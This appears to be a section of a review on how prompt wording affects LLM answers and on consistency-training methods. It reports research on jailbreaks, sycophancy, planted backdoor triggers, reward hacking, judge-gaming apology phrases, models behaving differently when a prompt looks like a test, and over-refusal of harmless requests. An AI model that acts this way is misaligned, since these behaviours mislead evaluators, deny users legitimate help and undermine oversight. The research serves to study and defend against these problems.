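In the robot experiments, the systematic errors mostly didn't cancel. The usual majority vote doesn't work for robot movements, so the experiments used the proposed movement closest to all the others.

| Instruction given to the robot | Tasks completed (%) |
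|---|---|
| The wording used in training | 85.6 |
| One paraphrase | 47.6 |
| Vote over three paraphrases | 53.2 |
| Vote over four samples of one paraphrase | 58.0 |

Voting recovered only a small part of the loss, and sampling one paraphrase did at least as well as using several. Further training on paraphrased instructions raised the success rate on paraphrases to 83.6%. The robot is an extreme case because its developers had trained it on one wording per task, while language models are trained on many wordings of the same request.

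### When more votes stop helping

If a model's most common answer is wrong, voting can be less accurate than taking a single answer, and training on majority answers carries the same risk. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting reduced small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few answers nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens reliably predicted which problems voting would help with.

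Across many problems, shared errors reduce the number of useful votes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, $N$ attempts are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, as Nitarach notes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 and forty as 3.1, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. Paraphrasing should help if it lowers the correlation without making the individual answers much worse. Nitarach tried to lower it by telling different attempts to use different strategies, such as working backward or starting with small cases. The three mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, all within the normal variation around 39.3. These prompts changed the method of solution and left the problem's wording alone.

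Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers to each problem from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched on and off. On MATH-500, turning thinking on raised the chance that two wrong answers to a problem were the same from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The chance rose for both models on all five benchmarks. The pattern remained when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so it isn't just due to the two modes failing on different problems.

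Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average, which leaves fewer problems for a vote to correct. Althoubi sampled only one wording of each problem, so the study doesn't show whether paraphrasing would stop the answers from repeating the same errors. It might if a particular phrase had caused the error, but probably not if the model lacked a fact or a method.

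### Newer tests and their cost

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared paraphrase voting with repeated sampling on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its own paraphrases and used at most 200 words of reasoning per answer. Paraphrase voting raised average accuracy by 1.8 points over a single answer, and repeated sampling raised it by 0.9, a difference of about 21 questions out of 2,400. Adding typos instead of paraphrasing made the answers disagree more often (on 38% of questions instead of 27%) but raised accuracy by only about 1.2 points, so more disagreement does not by itself improve accuracy.

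The two methods didn't always use the same number of answers. Kozodoi and colleagues chose two, four or six for each method and benchmark, based on a separate sample of questions. On MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, this meant six paraphrases against two samples of the original. If a model is right with probability $p$ and ties are broken at random, a vote between two answers is right with probability

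$$p^2+\tfrac12\cdot2p(1-p)=p$$

which is no better than a single answer. Repeated sampling still gained 1.25 points on MMMLU, probably by chance, and paraphrase voting led it there by only 1.5.

Paraphrase voting helped stronger models less. On MMMLU, it raised Haiku's accuracy by 2.75 points, Sonnet's by 2.0 and Opus's by 0.25, which is one question out of 400. Even with paraphrase voting, Haiku (82.5%) was less accurate than a single answer from Sonnet (85.5%).

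Voting over $k$ paraphrases takes $k+1$ calls to the model, because one call can write all the paraphrases, while sampling one wording $k$ times takes $k$ calls. For a reasoning model, nearly all the tokens should go to solving the problem $k$ times, since four solutions of 8,000 tokens each come to 32,000 tokens and four short paraphrases to a few hundred. Kozodoi and colleagues calculate that paraphrasing gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per extra dollar as repeated sampling, but this ratio depends on the same small differences in accuracy.

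*Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo et al., 2026) uses paraphrases to locate a faulty step in a model's solution. The method puts a paraphrase of the problem before the existing solution and finds the token whose probability drops most. It then tries other tokens at that point, finishes the solution under each wording, and picks the answer on which the original and the paraphrases agree most often. In one problem about a card game, the model had subtracted a player's lost points from her final score to find what she had won. Replacing "subtracting" with "winning" led to a correct solution. On 100 incorrect GSM8K solutions, changing tokens found this way helped much more than changing random ones. But if the model misread the original and every paraphrase in the same way, the method would flag no token and the final check would not catch the error.

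### What a standard form leaves out

A standard form is useful because it removes details that don't affect the answer, such as the emotional tone that lowered accuracy in *TEMPER*. For other questions, the tone or context is part of what the person is asking. Someone who asks "Is it safe to take two more of these tablets?" may have a headache, or may have just written that they can't go on. A converter that keeps only the drug and the dose would give the solver the same input in both cases, although the two people need very different responses.

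Emphasis can matter even in arithmetic. If someone asks how much each *roommate* will pay, the stress may mean that Jenna herself pays nothing, in which case \$300 is right. The restatement "five people split the bill" removes the only clue. Formal statements are more likely to lose such clues, because they leave out any hint that the writer didn't turn into a condition.

Rewriting a question can also remove instructions about the response. Kozodoi and colleagues prompt the model to copy answer options and format requirements exactly when paraphrasing, because a later program depends on them. A solver that receives only an equation also lacks the information that a ten-year-old asked the question and needed a simple explanation.

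One remedy is to give the solver both the standard form and the original prompt. The solver can then detect a lost condition or an unusual emphasis, but its answer may again depend on the wording. Another remedy, for ambiguous prompts, is to let the converter return several readings or ask the user which one they meant. In the electricity problem, the converter could ask in one sentence whether Jenna pays a share, which voting over paraphrases can't determine.

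## Questions without an answer key

The cake problem has one right answer, so if a model answers 10 to one wording and 8 to another, anyone can tell which answer to correct. Suppose instead that someone asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, and the model recommends telling her under one wording and staying out of it under another. If repeated runs rule out sampling noise, the wording affected the answer. But no test can show which answer the model should have given both times, and sensible people would disagree about it.

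The definitions of invariance and responsiveness also no longer apply, because both depend on the correct answer $a(q)$. Without an agreed $a(q)$, developers have to decide whether a new detail is irrelevant. "My friend" and "my sister" could be interchangeable in a word problem, but not in a request for advice. Decisions to refuse have a partial answer key, since nearly everyone agrees that models should refuse the most harmful requests. For many other requests, the right decision depends on who is asking and why.

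Plain paraphrase may be the smaller part of the problem. In the comparison of instant and thinking modes, frontier models already answered moral questions consistently across paraphrases. It is harder to decide which parts of the context should change the answer.

### Three hard cases

**A changed persona.** A user from Mexico who asks what people usually eat at a wedding should get a different answer than a user from the United States, but the answer shouldn't depend on whether the question is in Spanish or English. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) therefore measures consistency separately from adherence to the user's persona. A model that gives the Mexican user the American answer in every language is consistent but doesn't adapt to the user.

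The model itself can also take on a persona. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, put up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a famous or infamous person into the prompt, which can lead a model to speak as that person and adopt their views. They used facts about one dictator to train Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to answer as if the facts were absent. Two training methods eliminated the effect for all 44 test personas, but one of them also lowered the model's alignment scores in benign cases. Because the training treats every adopted persona as an error, the data would also need examples where role-play is the right response, such as when a history teacher asks the model to play Gandhi.

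**A stated profession.** Suppose someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller and adds that they are a nurse. The dose is a fact and should stay the same, but the level of detail can reasonably change. Whether the claim should make the model more willing to answer a riskier question depends on who makes such claims, which can't be determined from the prompt alone. Say that 1% of the people who ask a certain question intend harm, and 20% of the others mention a medical job. If 5% of those who intend harm also mention a medical job, only 0.25% of the people who mention one intend harm, so the claim is reassuring. If 80% of them do because they have learned that it works, the figure rises to 3.9%, and the claim is a warning sign.

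*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked language models whether medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt. Some prompts assigned the model a profession and country, and others did not. When no profession was assigned, the models' answers varied widely and only slightly favored staying the same.

**A sign that the prompt is a test** might lead a model to refuse a harmful request that it would comply with if the prompt looked real. The case for invariance is strong here because developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use. Deleting fake files is harmless, which is an argument for letting behavior differ in tests. But the model usually can't verify that the files are fake, and if it is less careful whenever a situation seems artificial, it will sometimes be wrong.

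This kind of invariance is difficult to train in practice because the developer needs a pair of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't. If the model recognizes both as tests, it behaves well on both, and the training has nothing to correct.

Gautam and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. They trained three such models to respond as they would without the phrase. After training, misbehavior fell to near zero when the phrase was present, and it also fell with paraphrases. The researchers knew which phrase triggered the misbehavior because they had planted the trigger.

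### Training on the model's own answer

If a model already behaves well on one version of a prompt, its answer to that version can serve as the answer key. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or surround a harmful request so that the model complies with it.

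Each training example has a clean prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $\tilde x$, which adds a user's opinion or a disguise. The model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes the same answer $y$ more probable after the wrapped prompt by minimizing

$$-\log P_\theta(y\mid\tilde x),\qquad y\sim P_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

where $P_0$ is the model before this training. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but the reference answer comes from the model itself. This method is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares hidden states instead of answers. It penalizes the squared distance between the hidden states for the two prompts, over the text that both prompts share at the end.

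In a first test, copying the clean hidden states directly into the wrapped run raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised it to 64%, about two-fifths of that improvement. Across the models tested, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally.

They differed more on jailbreaks. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off. The harmless requests were chosen because they look harmful.

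| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

BCT cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on one of the two benchmarks, but the model also refused more harmless requests. This is another case of excessive invariance, because the model learned to give the same refusal to prompts that only resemble harmful ones. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only 191 harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

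Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed who writes the training text. The model in training writes a response to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores every token of that same response. For token $y_t$, the difference is

$$\delta_t=\log P_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log P_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

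If a user wrongly insists on C, the model might give "C" a probability of 0.6 while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. Then $\delta_t=\log 6\approx1.8$, and training makes that token less probable. Unlike PPCL, this method also works on long chains of thought, because both probabilities are for the same text.

In the sycophancy tests, three reasoning models with reasoning switched on gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. BCT lowered scores on MATH-500 by 28 points in one case, while the new method largely avoided such losses. According to the abstract, the new method resisted about 99% of jailbreaks written by a model trained to defeat each defense, and BCT resisted 87%, on average. But according to the introduction, such an attacker broke 87% of the test cases against BCT. The new method does better in both accounts,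 but the size of its advantage is unclear.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues also reversed the setup. They gave a relevant safety fact to the frozen copy but not to the model in training, which learned to mention the fact unprompted. This trains a model to notice relevant details in a question rather than to ignore irrelevant ones. The better prompt in a pair can therefore be the longer one. For example, if a model behaved well only when it saw signs of a test, the better prompt would be the one that included those signs.

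All these methods depend on a person deciding which prompt is better and which differences the model should ignore. The sycophancy tests also use multiple-choice questions with known answers. They are good evidence that the methods work when a clean prompt leads to the right answer, but they don't show what a model should say about the friend's husband.

### Copying an error

If training succeeds completely, the model performs on the wrapped prompt exactly as it did on the clean one. This improves a model that gave good answers 90% of the time on the clean prompt and 50% on the wrapped one, but worsens a model for which those figures were 40% and 60%. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could become consistently unsafe this way. For the jailbreak experiments, they kept only examples where the model had refused the clean prompt.

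In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens without that safeguard. They trained models to have one of four faults and then applied seven consistency methods. The table shows the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs per method.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
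| Broad misbehavior learned from a narrow set of bad examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods almost always reduced the first two faults. ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs, and BCT did so in 13, though BCT's result could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute this to the models often being sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the training copied the fault. They also suggest that reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down easily, while sycophancy follows one stable pattern of validation and praise. Consistency training would then strengthen whatever behavior is already most stable, good or bad.

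The rise in sycophancy may not occur in finished products. Averaged over methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but lowered it by 0.2 points in versions trained to follow instructions. Harmful compliance rose more generally, increasing in 489 of 494 runs on a separate test scored from 0 to 1, with the average going from 0.003 to 0.113. Many kinds of further training can weaken a model's refusals, so consistency itself may not be the cause, but developers would still need to repeat their safety tests after consistency training.

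Copying can also remove something useful, because a user who says "I believe the answer is B" is sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four consistency methods, including ACT and BCT, and tested them with right and wrong suggestions. They wanted right suggestions to lose at most half as much influence as wrong ones. Instead, right suggestions lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much in seven of the eight combinations of model and method. In the eighth, BCT on Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 3.55 because the training barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions.

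This test is demanding because it measures the value of right suggestions on questions the model gets wrong by itself, where it may be unable to tell which suggestions are right. Still, checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one, and none of the methods taught the models to check answers. Even using the known answers to choose BCT's training examples mostly weakened its effect on both right and wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards right answers after both good and bad suggestions more promising, but it requires an answer key.

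The training was also narrow, since every suggestion in it came before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of its influence on either model. Putting suggestions in several places during BCT training made it work on suggestions at the end too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for suggestions at the start. Both models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so reasoning models may behave differently.

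### Anchor Invariance Regularization

Some open-ended questions have a closely related version whose answer a program can check. For example, a model can write a free response to a moral dilemma, or it can pick an option in a similar but clear-cut case. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), a method that uses the checkable versions as anchors for the open ones.

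Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the anchors and 50% of the open versions. Let $u_a$ and $u_o$ be these success rates. A symmetric objective rewards the average and penalizes the gap:

$$L_{\text{sym}}=-\tfrac12(u_a+u_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(u_a-u_o)^2$$

The anchored objective is

$$L_{\text{AIR}}=-\tfrac12(u_a+u_o)+\lambda\big(u_o-\text{sg}[u_a]\big)^2$$

where sg stands for stop-gradient. It tells the training program to treat $u_a$ as a fixed number when it works out how to reduce the penalty. With several open versions, the penalty is the sum of their squared gaps. The table uses $\lambda=5$ and holds the anchored target at 0.9.

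| Change | $u_a$ | $u_o$ | Symmetric loss | Anchored loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Open versions improve | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| Anchors get worse | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.55 | 0.20 |

Under the symmetric objective, the model can lower its loss by getting worse at the anchors. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever $\lambda$ is greater than 1 divided by the gap, which is 2.5 here. Under the anchored objective, getting worse at the anchors raises the loss, and the model can reduce the penalty only by moving the open versions.

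The guarantee covers only the penalty's gradient, according to the paper's appendix. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a change that improves the open versions can still harm the anchors. The program also remeasures the target at every step, so if the anchors fell to 0.7, the target for the open versions would fall to 0.7 too. The ordinary reward for correct anchors protects against such a fall.

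AIR fits into GRPO as an extra term. For each problem, the model writes three answers to each anchor and each open version, and GRPO computes the usual advantage $A$ within each group of three. The program then averages the rewards over all the anchors and over each open version, giving $\bar r_a$ and $\bar r_o$. For an answer $y$ to open version $o$ with reward $r$, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)+\lambda(\bar r_a-\bar r_o)\,r\log P_\theta(y\mid o)$$

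Anchors get only the first part, which is standard GRPO. The factor $\bar r_a-\bar r_o$ adds a comparison across wordings. If the open version scores below the anchors, the extra term pushes harder toward the open version's high-reward answers. If it scores above them, the sign reverses and the term pushes away from those answers. Wang and colleagues intend this to discourage answers that score well with the judge without being better, but it would also discourage open answers that really are better than the anchors.

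With rewards of 0 and 1 and the success rates above, a right open answer has an advantage of +1. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.0008, so the extra term adds $0.0008\times0.4\times1=0.00032$. The paper's rewards are larger, but with the formula as written, the term would still contribute only a percent or two of the total update. It would be surprising if such a small term caused large gains, unless the code scales the two parts differently. The term does provide a signal when all three answers earn the same reward, where GRPO provides none.

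### Its results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of harmful requests, moral choices and GSM8K mathematics problems. The mathematics anchors were multiple-choice and true-or-false versions of the problems, the safety anchors required answers in a strict format, and the moral anchors were clear-cut cases. Programs graded the anchors. A frozen copy of Qwen judged the open-ended safety and moral answers during training, and GPT-4.1 judged them in the final tests.

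Group accuracy is the share of problems on which the model gets every version right, so it is a form of worst-case accuracy. The table gives group accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, whose prompts came from different models and procedures than the training prompts.

| Training | Safety (%) | Moral reasoning (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 | 23.1 |
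| GRPO with symmetric penalty | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 | 18.3 |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 | 56.5 |

The abstract reports gains of 12.71% in "in-distribution group accuracy" and 33.49% in "out-of-distribution consistency". Both are percentage-point gains in group accuracy over plain GRPO, averaged across the three subjects. The first is a rise from 56.69% to 69.40%, a relative gain of 22%, and the second is a rise from 23.05% to 56.54%, a relative gain of 145%.

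The gains in safety and moral reasoning are large, and they also appear with GSPO, a later method related to GRPO. The mathematics results are mixed. With GRPO, AIR gained 20 points on out-of-distribution problems but solved one fewer in-distribution problem. With GSPO, it lost 3.5 points on out-of-distribution problems. This fits the theory, since a program can check most mathematics answers in any format, so the anchors add little. But AIR has not yet been shown to fix the problem of reworded mathematics questions. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 100 to 140 problems per subject.

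The symmetric penalty did badly in safety and moral reasoning, as Wang and colleagues predicted, but their proof may not explain why. If the penalty's weight was anywhere near AIR's 0.0008, it was far below the threshold at which the proof applies.

In another test, the researchers replaced the safety judge with a program that gave full marks to any open answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO learned to produce such phrases without becoming safer. The model trained with AIR also learned to produce them, but a proper judge rated its answers much safer. This is the best evidence that anchors can compensate for an unreliable judge.

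AIR compares average rewards, not the answers themselves. If the model advises telling the friend under one wording and keeping quiet under another, and the judge gives both responses similarly high rewards, there is no gap to penalize. The method therefore encourages equal quality across wordings, not the same advice. That may be reasonable for a true dilemma. Someone must still write the anchors, and any mistakes about right and wrong in the clear-cut cases would spread to the open ones.

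### Rewording the tests themselves

Alignment evaluations, which measure behavior such as honesty and sycophancy, also depend on how their prompts are worded. In 2026, participants in ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, spent five days testing how much the wording matters. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of a few base prompts, changing features such as formatting, typos, tone and framing. They gave these to 14 models in evaluations of honesty, sycophancy and attempts to persuade people of harmful things. Other language models scored the responses.

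They warn that the data were noisy and that almost every combination of evaluation, model and variation gave inconsistent results. More capable models were not clearly more stable, and deeper changes to a prompt did not have clearly larger effects than superficial ones. The honesty and persuasion evaluations had only two base prompts each, and sycophancy had three, so a quirk of one prompt could affect a whole result. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction.

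The project ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. In the sycophancy evaluation, nearly all the models' responses changed more between variations than between repeats of the original. This pattern was weaker in the other two evaluations. An average of four responses varies more by chance than an average of 20, so the comparison is fair only if it allows for the different numbers of runs.

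One variation, framing a request as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. The participants caution against reading too much into a single pattern picked from so many. Hypothetical framing may also change what is being asked. Someone who asks what a model would say if a plan were sound has asked it to assume that the plan is sound, so agreeing with that assumption isn't necessarily sycophancy.
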